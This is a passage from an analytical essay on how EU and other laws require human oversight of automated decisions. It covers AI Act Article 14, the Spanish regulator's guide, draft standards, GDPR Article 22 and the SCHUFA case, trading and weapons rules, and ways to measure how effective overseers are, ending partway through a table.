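The most serious objection is that letting the system act first and reviewing the result later seems perverse if oversight exists to protect fundamental rights. A family wrongly refused benefits for six weeks may fall behind with the rent and lose its home, and back payment will not undo that. A defender of human-on-the-loop oversight can reply that Article 14 covers minimising risks as well as preventing them, and that a reviewer who finds a fault and has it corrected may spare thousands of later claimants the same harm.

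This reply is more convincing for safety than for rights. A factory can aim for fewer accidents overall, but a claimant's rights belong to that claimant, who isn't helped if the next thousand are treated correctly. So where an output is hard to undo, there is a strong case that somebody must be able to intervene before it takes effect. An overnight hold gives an official time to do so. The objection therefore counts against relying on after-the-fact review for such outputs, and much less against on-the-loop oversight as a whole.

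On the wording alone, an agency can satisfy Article 14 without approving each decision if its overseers can intervene in individual cases, stop the system and act early enough to prevent the harm in question. This is an interpretation, and the Court of Justice has final authority over what the article means. The first regulator to publish detailed advice took a stricter view.

### The Spanish regulator's guide

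Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published a guide to Article 14 that, unlike the Act, uses the loop terms (AESIA, 2025). The guide came out of a pilot "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which companies try out compliance together with the authorities. It is not binding, and AESIA plans to revise it as European standards and guidelines appear, but it shows how a national authority might approach an inspection.

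AESIA treats the choice between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight as the way to implement points (d) and (e). Its three levels of oversight have the same names as the arrangements in the 2019 European guidelines. AESIA says that organisations must always take human-in-command into account, and it defines the other two levels by when the person acts. In human-in-the-loop oversight, which AESIA calls *ex ante*, a person intervenes in every action, and AESIA describes the action as partly automated. In human-on-the-loop oversight, which it calls *ex post*, the system acts fully automatically and a person oversees the action afterwards, with the possibility of reversing it.

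AESIA says that human-in-the-loop oversight is usually recommended for high-risk uses, even when the volume of actions is high. On-the-loop oversight is "not particularly recommended", because effects that are difficult to reverse could harm fundamental rights. At either level, the system must have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and must record what it proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did. The deployer chooses the level of oversight and documents the choice, while the provider builds the mechanisms that make it possible.

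One of the guide's two running examples closely resembles the benefits agency case. Software analyses families' applications for aid and proposes an amount, and a public official examines each application and sets the final sum. AESIA says that this use requires a human in the loop, mainly because of the decision's effect, but also because the system only makes proposals and no immediate action is needed. In the other example, an insulin pump system proposes each dose, and a doctor validates or adjusts it before the patient takes it, because a wrong dose could immediately damage the patient's health.

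The guide is the best official support for the view that on-the-loop oversight falls short, but that support is limited. AESIA defines on-the-loop oversight as intervention after the action and objects that some effects are hard to reverse. This objection barely applies when an official can pull a letter during an overnight hold. None of AESIA's levels covers this arrangement, because the official acts before the letter takes effect but does not have to act on every letter. AESIA also calls on-the-loop oversight "not particularly recommended", which is far weaker than "unlawful", and the guide includes it as one of the possible levels.

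The examples are also easy cases for approval, because a person has time to review each proposal and the system was built to make proposals. A pump that adjusted the dose every few minutes could not wait for a doctor to approve each change, and the guide offers no advice for that case beyond its general preference. AESIA itself observes that intervening in every action is often impossible at high volumes, but it recommends doing so even then, and the two positions are hard to reconcile. A provider who followed the advice literally might have to abandon the product or add a person who approves proposals without reading them.

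For that last problem, AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode. During testing or training, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, such as an amount of aid that does not match a family's income, so the organisation can see whether officials notice. AESIA wants this mode confined to test environments, since a planted error in live use could become a real one. The method would work equally well for people monitoring a dashboard, and an agency would learn more about its oversight this way than by choosing a label for it.

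### The draft European standard

The EU relies on European technical standards, called harmonised standards, to turn phrases such as "commensurate with the risks" into requirements that an engineer can implement. Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. A provider may comply in another way, but must then show that its own method is adequate.

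The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. In February 2026 VDE still described a single planned document on logging, transparency and human oversight, but oversight now has its own part, written by a working group of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a published abstract of the draft, says the standard is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The standard would therefore affect the benefits agency mainly through the software it buys.

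The German standards institute published the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The full text costs at least €105, but the table of contents is free. Under risk management, it lists clauses on "Reaction timeframe" and "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The drafters evidently recognise that some systems act too fast for anyone to intervene. The heading does not show what a provider must then do, but the clause might require other safeguards, a slower system or a decision not to sell it.

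The draft standard sorts oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Judging by their names, the first resembles after-the-fact review and the last resembles real-time monitoring. Alert-triggered intervention is named for what brings a person in, and the alert could come before or after an output takes effect.

None of the three category names refers to approving every decision. The closest clause in the table of contents, "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", is in the part on remote biometric identification, where the Act itself requires verification. This fits the view that approval is a special case. But headings are weak evidence, and they don't show that the draft accepts retrospective review alone. The draft might require providers to combine the categories, or allow the lightest only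 for small risks.

Other headings in the draft could affect the dispute over the word "or" in point (d). The draft has separate clauses on the functions "Disregard", "Override" and "Reverse", and another on moving the system to a safe state. If the final version requires providers to build all of these, a provider who offers only later reversal could not rely on the standard. The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 mentions only awareness of it. Another clause covers "Overload and conflict", which is likely to be a problem for anyone who supervises 2,000 decisions a day.

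The drafters can still change all this. CEN-CENELEC's companion draft, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), states that it may change without notice and should not be referred to as a European Standard. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, took up how these standards are developed. Her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to make the process more open. The complaint has some weight here because committees of technical experts may in effect decide how much time an official must have before a refusal reaches a claimant.

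The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are also drafting a standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC DIS 42105 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Comments on the draft closed on 16 February 2026. Its scope statement explains human oversight as "human control and monitoring of AI systems", which describes supervision more readily than approval. The draft offers guidance to organisations of all types, and ISO/IEC present it as an extension of an earlier specification on controllability (ISO/IEC, 2024). That specification covers whether people can observe a system's state and change it, how control passes between machine and person, and what the handover requires. The time a handover takes matters because a person who needs two minutes to understand a situation cannot use a one-minute warning. An international standard does not by itself bring the presumption of compliance, so a provider who followed only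 ISO/IEC 42105 would still have to justify its design under Article 14.

### The Commission's guidelines and the new dates

Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk classification, an agency cannot avoid Article 14 by having a person approve every refusal and arguing that the software merely assists. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it changes neither the system's purpose nor its area of use. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte interprets the draft the same way in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, and adds that a separate exemption remains possible under Article 6(3) of the Act, though never for systems that profile people.

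Approving every decision therefore does not remove the duty of oversight. The agency with forty approvers must still ensure that somebody can monitor the software, recognise its limits and stop it. This is consistent with Baum and Laux's separation of the two roles, although the guidelines concern classification and do not interpret Article 14. The guidelines also cover AI agents. According to Arthur Cox, the Commission would assess several systems as a whole where they coordinate linked actions that serve a high-risk purpose, so a company could not avoid high-risk classification by splitting one decision among several agents.

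The European Commission published these guidelines as a draft for consultation, and even the final version will not be binding. In the draft, the Commission promises further guidelines on how to comply with the requirements for high-risk systems, and an official interpretation of Article 14 would belong there. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) calls for compliance guidelines by 1 August 2027.

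The same regulation postponed the duties themselves, which were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, law enforcement and access to essential services such as benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators explained that standards, guidance and national authorities were all behind schedule, and that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs too much.

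Even with the delay, the standard may not arrive in time. The Commission wanted to tie the deadline to the availability of standards, but the final agreement set fixed dates instead, according to *next stop on the digital omnibus*, an account of the reform by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Providers may therefore have to work from the text of Article 14 alone.

The Act allows even more time for software already in use. Its high-risk duties generally apply to a system that was on the market before a cut-off date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. The rules are stricter for systems intended for public authorities, but the Commission's draft guidelines give their providers and deployers until 2 August 2030 to comply. A benefits agency that installed its software before the cut-off date and doesn't significantly change the design could keep sending automatic refusals until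 then without meeting Article 14, though other laws on automated decisions would still apply.

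## Laws that require a human decision and laws that accept a power to intervene

For an agency that sends automatic refusals, the most important of those other laws is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and doesn't depend on the AI Act's deadlines. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a refusal of benefits does. In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 22 requires a gate, which stays shut until a person acts, whereas a switch can satisfy most of Article 14 of the AI Act.

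### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may decide by machine alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under these exceptions, the article therefore requires a power to correct the decision rather than a human decision at the outset.

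A benefits agency will usually rely on the second exception. German social law, for instance, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision as long as nothing in the case calls for an official to handle it. The authority must still consider relevant facts that the claimant supplies and the automatic procedure would have missed. In a country without such a law, the agency would probably need to involve a person in every refusal, because a claimant who needs the money can hardly consent freely.

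Europe's data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person involved must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. An official who clicks "approve" without reading is in the loop under Baum and Laux's definition but does not satisfy Article 22 as the authorities interpret it.

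The two tests may also differ in the other direction. If the agency holds its letters overnight and an official reads one refusal in full, judges it correct and lets it go out, the official is still on the loop. But Baum and Laux add that such attention certifies the output, because the official would have stopped a defective one. A court might well accept that a person took part in that decision, but it is unlikely to accept this for the other 1,999 letters if nobody opened them.

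In December 2023 the Court of Justice considered whether a company could avoid the rule by producing a score and leaving the decision to its customers (C-634/21). A lender had refused a loan to a woman in Germany after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method only in outline and said that its customers, the lenders, took the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score leads to a refusal almost every time.

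The court ruled that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that if the score did not count, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because SCHUFA could say that it decides nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody affected has complained.

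The judgment concerned two separate companies and does not settle what happens when an agency's own officials confirm its software's suggestions, but the reasoning carries over fairly easily. If officials confirm 1,990 of 2,000 suggested refusals, a claimant can argue that the agency draws strongly on the software, even if an official enters each decision. The agency can answer that the software's suggestions are good. To support that answer, it would need to show how long officials spend on each file and whether they reject the suggestions that are wrong.

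### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends much of the EU's digital law. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the two proposals in the package. The one that postponed parts of the AI Act is already law, while the one on the GDPR is still under negotiation.

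European Digital Rights, a network of civil rights organisations, objects in a position paper that the Commission's wording turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into something closer to a permission with conditions (EDRi, 2026). The list of permitted cases would stay the same, but courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, so a company that wants to automate a doubtful case would have a better argument under a permission.

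The second change, which probably matters more in practice, is that the Commission wanted a decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. Humans can take almost any decision that a lender or insurer automates, so the contract exception would cover very little if "necessary" excluded those decisions. The looser reading lets companies automate most contract decisions.

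The member states resisted the first change. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, appeared to have removed the new structure. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, again includes a right not to be subject to such decisions. The draft is closer to the Commission's position on necessity. Its explanatory recital seems to allow an organisation to automate a decision that a human could also take, though the organisation should choose the least intrusive of equally effective automated methods.

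EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions can begin once the European Parliament has its own position. Parliament will probably adopt one in February 2027, and any line of the text may change before a final agreement, as Cornelißen (2026) cautions in *Daten-Omnibus*. Until then, Article 22 applies in its original form.

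### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how much the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

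The words "in the taking of the decision" exclude someone who only reviews past refusals, and probably also an official who could have stopped the decision but never looked at the claim. The word "meaningful" excludes rubber-stamping, but the Act sets no minimum time or level of attention. It lets ministers specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement.

British law is less strict than EU law about significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. For most personal data, an organisation may make such decisions if it informs people, lets them make representations, gives them access to human intervention and lets them contest the result. The decisions remain prohibited, with exceptions, mainly when they use sensitive data, such as information about health. With these safeguards, a British agency could therefore automatically refuse a claim that depends only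 on income. For a disability claim, it would need either a meaningfully involved official or a specific legal ground.

### Gates for the gravest decisions

Canada's federal government ties the need for a human decision to how hard the effects are to undo. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department completes a questionnaire about each system, which assigns the system to one of four impact levels:

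- Level I: little or no impact, with effects that are reversible and brief.
- Level II: moderate impact, with effects that are likely to be reversible and short-lived.
- Level III: high impact, with effects that can be difficult to reverse and are ongoing.
- Level IV: very high impact, with effects that are irreversible and perpetual.

At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process, and a person must make the final decision.

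This rule is far more usable than the AI Act's requirement that oversight be "commensurate with the risks", because a department can use it to determine whether it needs a gate. However, it assigns one level to the whole system, even though the reversibility of a decision depends on the claimant. Someone without savings may lose their home after a month without a small payment, which would only inconvenience someone with savings. Departments also complete the questionnaire themselves, so one that wants to automate has a reason to answer optimistically.

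The AI Act has its own strict rule for remote biometric identification, which picks people out, often from a crowd, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Under Article 14(5), two people must separately verify each match before anyone acts on it. According to the text on the European Commission's page, they must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Because the rule restricts only action on a match, the system may keep scanning and flagging without anyone's approval.

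Suppose a system scans 50,000 faces a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, producing 50 false matches. If a single verifier wrongly confirms one false match in ten, five get through each day. If two verifiers with that error rate must both confirm a match, and they err independently, one gets through every two days (50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 a day). The gain shrinks if the second verifier can see the first one's answer or if both are looking at the same blurred picture. Requiring two confirmations also means rejecting more true matches. If each verifier wrongly rejects one true match in ten, the pair confirm only 81% of them.

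The requirement for two people does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these fields can lead to arrest or detention, so the exception weakens the rule where people have most to lose. Defenders of the exception can cite urgency, because a suspect may have left the station by the time a second officer has looked. Articles 5(3) and 26(10) of the Act still forbid the police to take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone solely on the output of such a system, so one officer may be enough but needs grounds besides the match.

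### Algorithmic trading, a law built around a switch

Well before the AI Act, financial regulators had to deal with machines that act too fast for a person to approve each action. An investment firm's software can send thousands of orders in a second, more than anyone could read. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, which sets the organisational rules for EU firms that trade by algorithm, requires human control before, during and after trading, but does not require anyone to read every order.

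| When | What the firm must do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Before an algorithm trades | Have a designated person authorise it, and set limits on the instruments, the prices, values and numbers of orders, the positions and the venues | 5 and 8 |
| As each order goes out | Run automatic checks that block or cancel orders outside limits on price, value or volume | 15 |
| During trading hours | Monitor all algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the relevant event | 16 |
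| In an emergency | Be able to cancel immediately any or all unexecuted orders (the "kill functionality") | 12 |
| By the following trading day | Receive alerts from a surveillance system that looks for market manipulation | 13 |
| Every year | Assess and validate its systems, algorithms and controls | 9 |

Suppose a faulty data feed makes an algorithm send 1,000 buy orders a second for the same share. Automatic checks stop any order priced too far from the market but let orders within the limits through. An alert can take up to five seconds to reach the monitoring staff, by which time the algorithm may have sent 5,000 orders. If a member of staff then needs 30 seconds to understand the alert and use the kill function, the algorithm may send another 30,000. The kill function cancels orders that are still waiting, but it cannot reverse purchases already made.

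Another control in Article 15 would probably have acted first. The firm must count how often a strategy repeats itself, and after a preset number of repetitions the system shuts the strategy off until a designated staff member switches it back on. So in a fast failure, the people who set the limits months earlier protect the firm during the first seconds, and the people monitoring trading contain the damage afterwards. The later surveillance looks for patterns that neither group could see in a single order, such as manipulation spread over a whole day.

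The regulation requires a human decision before a strategy is switched back on, and also before a firm sends an order that its automatic checks have blocked. The firm may send such an order only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after risk management staff have verified it and a designated individual has authorised it. The law thus accepts a power to switch the system off as oversight of ordinary operation, but requires a human decision once there are signs of trouble. A benefits agency could easily do the same. Its software could send ordinary refusals by itself, but stop if the refusal rate in one district doubled, and restart only after a named official had looked into the cause.

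The rules also require both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk control function to monitor it. The risk control function must not report to the trader and must be able to hold the trader to account. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be able to reach somebody who does at all times. Separating these roles reduces the conflict of interest that arises when people oversee their own work.

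As a precedent for Article 14, the regulation is good evidence that EU law accepts supervision without approval where approval is impossible. It is weaker evidence for the benefits agency, which could delay its letters overnight with little disruption. A trading firm also loses money from many of its own algorithm's mistakes, so it has a strong motive to set tight limits, whereas the agency's mistakes harm the claimant. Money can usually make up for a bad trade, but it does much less to make up for a lost home.

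### Weapons rules that leave the choice open

US policy on autonomous weapons doesn't specify whether a human must decide on each use of force or only be able to intervene. The Defense Department's 2023 Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify when they must exercise it. The United States told other governments at the UN in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that human judgment need not mean manual control of the weapon. A commander who switches on a defensive gun for two hours, in an area known to be free of friendly aircraft, may meet the standard without seeing a target.

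The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before the department develops them and again before it fields them. It exempts some weapons that an operator supervises and can override, such as those that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they do not select people as targets. The exemption makes military sense, but it allows lighter review because an operator can intervene, in the situations where the operator has the least time to do so, such as the half second a C-RAM operator has to veto.

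The vagueness here is deliberate, since American policy on nuclear weapons is much more definite. The 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

International law has not settled the matter either. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, but at the end of November 2026 they still had no agreed text of rules. Under the guiding principles they adopted in 2019, interaction between people and machines "may take various forms" and may occur at various stages of a weapon's life. That wording is compatible with approval of each target, a veto, and limits on where and how long a weapon operates. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that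 target people and requiring, for the rest, both advance limits and supervision by someone who can intervene in time. Under this proposal, a human approver would not make an autonomous attack on a person acceptable.

### Reasons to insist on a human decision

Laws require a human decision for reasons beyond preventing errors. Suppose an agency could either hold automated decisions overnight so that a good monitor could intervene, or have forty officials approve them, and both methods produced the same number of wrongful refusals. If only errors mattered, the agency should choose the cheaper method. People who would still insist on a human decision appeal to dignity, the right to be heard and the need for someone to answer for each decision.

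The argument from dignity has been most prominent in the weapons debate. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that a human being should take the decision to use lethal force and bear the weight of each life lost. Put generally, the argument runs as follows:

1. A decision that seriously harms someone respects that person only if somebody who understands what the harm means has considered their case.
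2. A machine does not understand this.
3. Someone who merely could have intervened has not considered the case.
4. So a serious and harmful decision requires a person who considers it before it takes effect.

The first premise is the doubtful one. Tax offices calculate penalties for late payment automatically, and few people feel degraded by it. They might object if the sum were wrong or if nobody would listen afterwards, but those are different complaints. The premise is much more plausible for killing, imprisonment or the removal of a child, where the decision is a judgment on a person's whole life. Refusals of benefits fall somewhere in between. There is little to consider when a claimant earns €50 more than the limit, but a great deal when the refusal depends on whether the claimant is too ill to work.

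The second premise depends on disputed questions about minds, but the argument doesn't require settling them as long as today's eligibility software understands nothing about hunger. The third premise holds for a monitor who never opened the file, but not for one who read it and let the decision stand. Even if all the premises hold, they support human consideration, which an on-the-loop official can sometimes provide.

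Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, raises another objection in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He thinks people would do better with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, because human decision-makers are often biased and inconsistent. This objection is weaker if we assume that humans and machines err equally. Otherwise it is serious, because a claimant might reasonably prefer a correct payment from a machine to a wrong one from a respectful human.

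The right to be heard has a firmer legal basis. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person the right to be heard before the EU's institutions take an individual measure that would adversely affect them, and the Court of Justice applies the same principle to national authorities when they act within EU law. Because the hearing must come before the measure, a claimant who can complain only after a payment has stopped has had a review, which is valuable but is a different right.

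This right requires a human decision only if software cannot hear a claimant. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, defends a similar view in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). Binns argues that software which generalises from earlier cases cannot treat a case purely on its own merits, so justice of that kind needs human judgement. A claimant might explain that the money in their account belongs to a sick neighbour for whom they do the shopping. Software that wasn't designed to consider this fact will count the money as savings. A system that can read the explanation may still handle it well, so it is less certain that only a person can hear a claimant than it was when software could only process a form. But the claimant also has an interest in persuading someone who can depart from the usual treatment, and an agency rarely wants to give its software that freedom.

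Even so, the right doesn't require a person in every decision. The agency could send a notice of intended refusal and give the claimant two weeks to reply. An official would read every reply and decide those cases. If no reply came, the refusal would take effect automatically. The agency would hear everyone who wanted to speak before a refusal could harm them, and officials would spend their time on contested cases. But the people who most need help may be the least likely to answer a letter, so silence is poor evidence that a refusal is right.

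The demand for someone answerable also arises in war. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow found nobody who could be held responsible for deaths caused by a truly autonomous weapon, because the programmers could not foresee what it would do, the commander did not control it, and punishing the machine makes no sense. If a human decided on each attack, that person could be held responsible.

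That conclusion assumes that only the person who takes an individual decision can be responsible for it, which is not how ordinary institutions work. The head of a hospital may have to answer for an infection that spread because of a bad cleaning rota, even without ever having entered the ward. Similarly, the trading rules require a firm to be able to identify the algorithm behind each order and the trader, desk or client responsible for it, although no trader approved the order. An agency could likewise name an official who answers for each day's refusals and has the power to stop them. But the claimant may lose an explanation from somebody who weighed the particular case, which the official could give only by reviewing the file afterwards.

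An objection to all these arguments is that a nominal approver provides none of the protections they are meant to secure. An official who approves a refusal every 14 seconds has not considered the claimant's situation or read their explanation, and could not give reasons if asked. The official's name on the file does give managers someone to blame. Wagner calls this quasi-automation, and it may leave the claimant worse off by hiding that a machine decided.

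The reply is correct about nominal approvers, and experiments on how people approve machine suggestions provide evidence of how common they are. It does not refute the arguments about dignity and a fair hearing, because their defenders want a person to consider each claim properly, which a nominal approver does not do. But proper consideration takes up the working hours that the agency hoped to save, so a law that requires a human decision on every claim will tend to get nominal ones. A legislator who cares about dignity or a fair hearing therefore has reason to require human decisions only in cases where the decision is hard to reverse or depends on judgement, and to require enough time for each.

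## When oversight counts as effective

A power to intervene protects a claimant only if the overseer can use it well. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system "effectively", but the Act does not define the word. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposed a definition that several later frameworks have adopted.

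They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly reducing risk. People also expect other things of a human in the loop. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, lists eight roles, including giving reasons, bearing liability, preserving jobs and signalling that some regulatory work has been done. An official could perform several of these roles well and still miss nearly every wrongful refusal, so whether oversight is effective depends on its purpose.

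### Four conditions

According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer must meet four conditions to be effective, and meeting all four is enough. The conditions are causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who works beside a factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough to overrule its recommendations and report faults to the provider. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence. An alert, well-informed and conscientious official at the benefits agency would lack only causal power if they marked a wrong refusal "hold" but the mailing software ignored the mark and sent the letter.

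Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would achieve. This knowledge need not be perfect. For example, an official may be able and willing to withdraw any letter but lack epistemic access because the screen shows only a claim number and the word "refused".

Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. But that person also doesn't know what is on the screen, so the example mixes a lack of self-control with a lack of knowledge. A clearer example is an official who sees refusals double within an hour, understands that the software is faulty and wants to stop it, but freezes in panic. Someone can act quickly and still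 have self-control, and Sterz and colleagues count even hitting the stop button by reflex.

An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks while giving other interests their proper weight. A racist who oversees an admissions system might use their power, knowledge and self-control to do harm, by overruling the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. More commonly, an official might let a wrong refusal stand because every override requires a written report. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, accepts that designers cannot rule out ill will, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

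The first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility on a common philosophical account, so Sterz and colleagues define an effective overseer as a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. If this is right, an agency that gives its official no real power or information also loses the right to blame that official. People seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These feelings don't establish who was responsible, and Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their account as a definition of legal responsibility.

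### The conditions and Article 14(4)

Sterz and colleagues match the abilities listed in Article 14(4) to their conditions as follows.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | Condition |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | Epistemic access |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access and self-control |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse an output | Causal power and self-control |
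| (e) Intervene in the system or stop it | Causal power and self-control |

Almost nothing in the list corresponds to fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues note that the Act's fines give companies a strong incentive to comply, but the organisation pays the fine, and the official may work for a manager who wants fewer overrides. The list also matches self-control less closely than the table suggests, because a stop button lets an official halt the system but does nothing to keep them attentive.

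Point (c) concerns the system's output, but an overseer often needs to understand its input too. If the software misreads a monthly income of €1,200 as €12,000, its refusal will make sense given that figure, and only an official who can see both the figure and the payslip will notice the error.

### Whether the four conditions are enough

The definition makes the four conditions jointly sufficient. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that casts doubt on that claim. In it, 18 final-year medical students and 30 qualified doctors classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system was 96% accurate, but its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten,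 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked and reject any advice. Their accuracy still fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last as the system got worse. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable.

Half of them had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, a technique meant to keep people thinking for themselves. Their unaided answers stayed about equally accurate throughout. But in the last block only 52% of their final answers were correct, fewer than before they saw the advice, so some of them had given up a correct answer. The researchers suspect that participants doubted themselves sooner than they doubted the machine, because their self-confidence fell faster than their trust in it. The experiment was artificial, with a rapid collapse and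 no patient to examine, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in a clinic.

These overseers had causal power, plenty of time and presumably good intentions. They lacked epistemic access, because they didn't know the system was failing, so their failure is consistent with the definition. But the definition requires "sufficient" knowledge, and one can describe almost any failure afterwards as a lack of sufficient knowledge. This protects the definition from refutation, and it means an organisation can't use it to tell in advance whether its overseers will succeed.

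Oversight by a group can fail even when each member meets all four conditions. Two officials, for example, may each leave a doubtful refusal to the other, a risk that Gaube and colleagues found in their hiring case. The fault lies in how the agency divided the work. Each official could be said to lack knowledge of the other's plans, but improving either official would not fix the problem.

Sterz and colleagues defend leaving "sufficient" vague because overseers need different amounts of power and knowledge for different uses, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. Their conditions are most useful as a checklist when oversight is failing or likely to fail, but measuring how well it works requires counting errors.

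### Detecting errors

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and they propose to study it with signal detection theory. Psychologists use this theory to separate how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily the person reports one of them. For an official who checks refusals, there are four possible results:

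- a hit: the official flags a wrong refusal
- a miss: the official lets a wrong refusal through
- a false alarm: the official flags a sound refusal
- a correct rejection: the official leaves a sound refusal alone

Sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong refusals from sound ones. The decision threshold, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker discuss as response bias, is how much evidence the official needs before flagging a refusal.

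In an invented example, the agency's software issues 10,000 refusals in a week, 200 of them wrong. An official flags 70% of the wrong refusals and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. The result is 140 hits, 60 misses and 980 false alarms. Only one in eight of the 1,120 flags is right, even though the official is fairly good at the job. Sound refusals outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 10% of them produces many false alarms.

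The effect of oversight also depends on what the official does after a flag. If the official takes a ten-minute second look at each flagged case, the reviews take about 187 hours and correct 140 wrong refusals. If the official instead grants every flagged case without a second look, this corrects the same 140 refusals but creates 980 wrong grants. A mistaken payment may be less harmful than a mistaken refusal, but the week ends with 1,040 wrong decisions, compared with 200 if nobody had intervened.

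*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, gives the standard formulas. If H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For the official, z(0.7) is 0.52 and z(0.1) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.8 and c is about 0.38. A d′ of zero would mean the official was guessing. A positive c means the official leans towards leaving refusals alone.

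The same official could flag refusals more or less readily without getting better at telling them apart. The next table keeps d′ at 1.8 and changes only the threshold. Its last column shows how many times as bad as a false alarm a miss would have to be for each threshold to be the best choice, counting only the harm from mistakes.

| How readily the official flags | Wrong refusals caught | Wrong refusals missed | Sound refusals flagged | Share of flags that are right | Best if a miss is this many times as costly as a false alarm |
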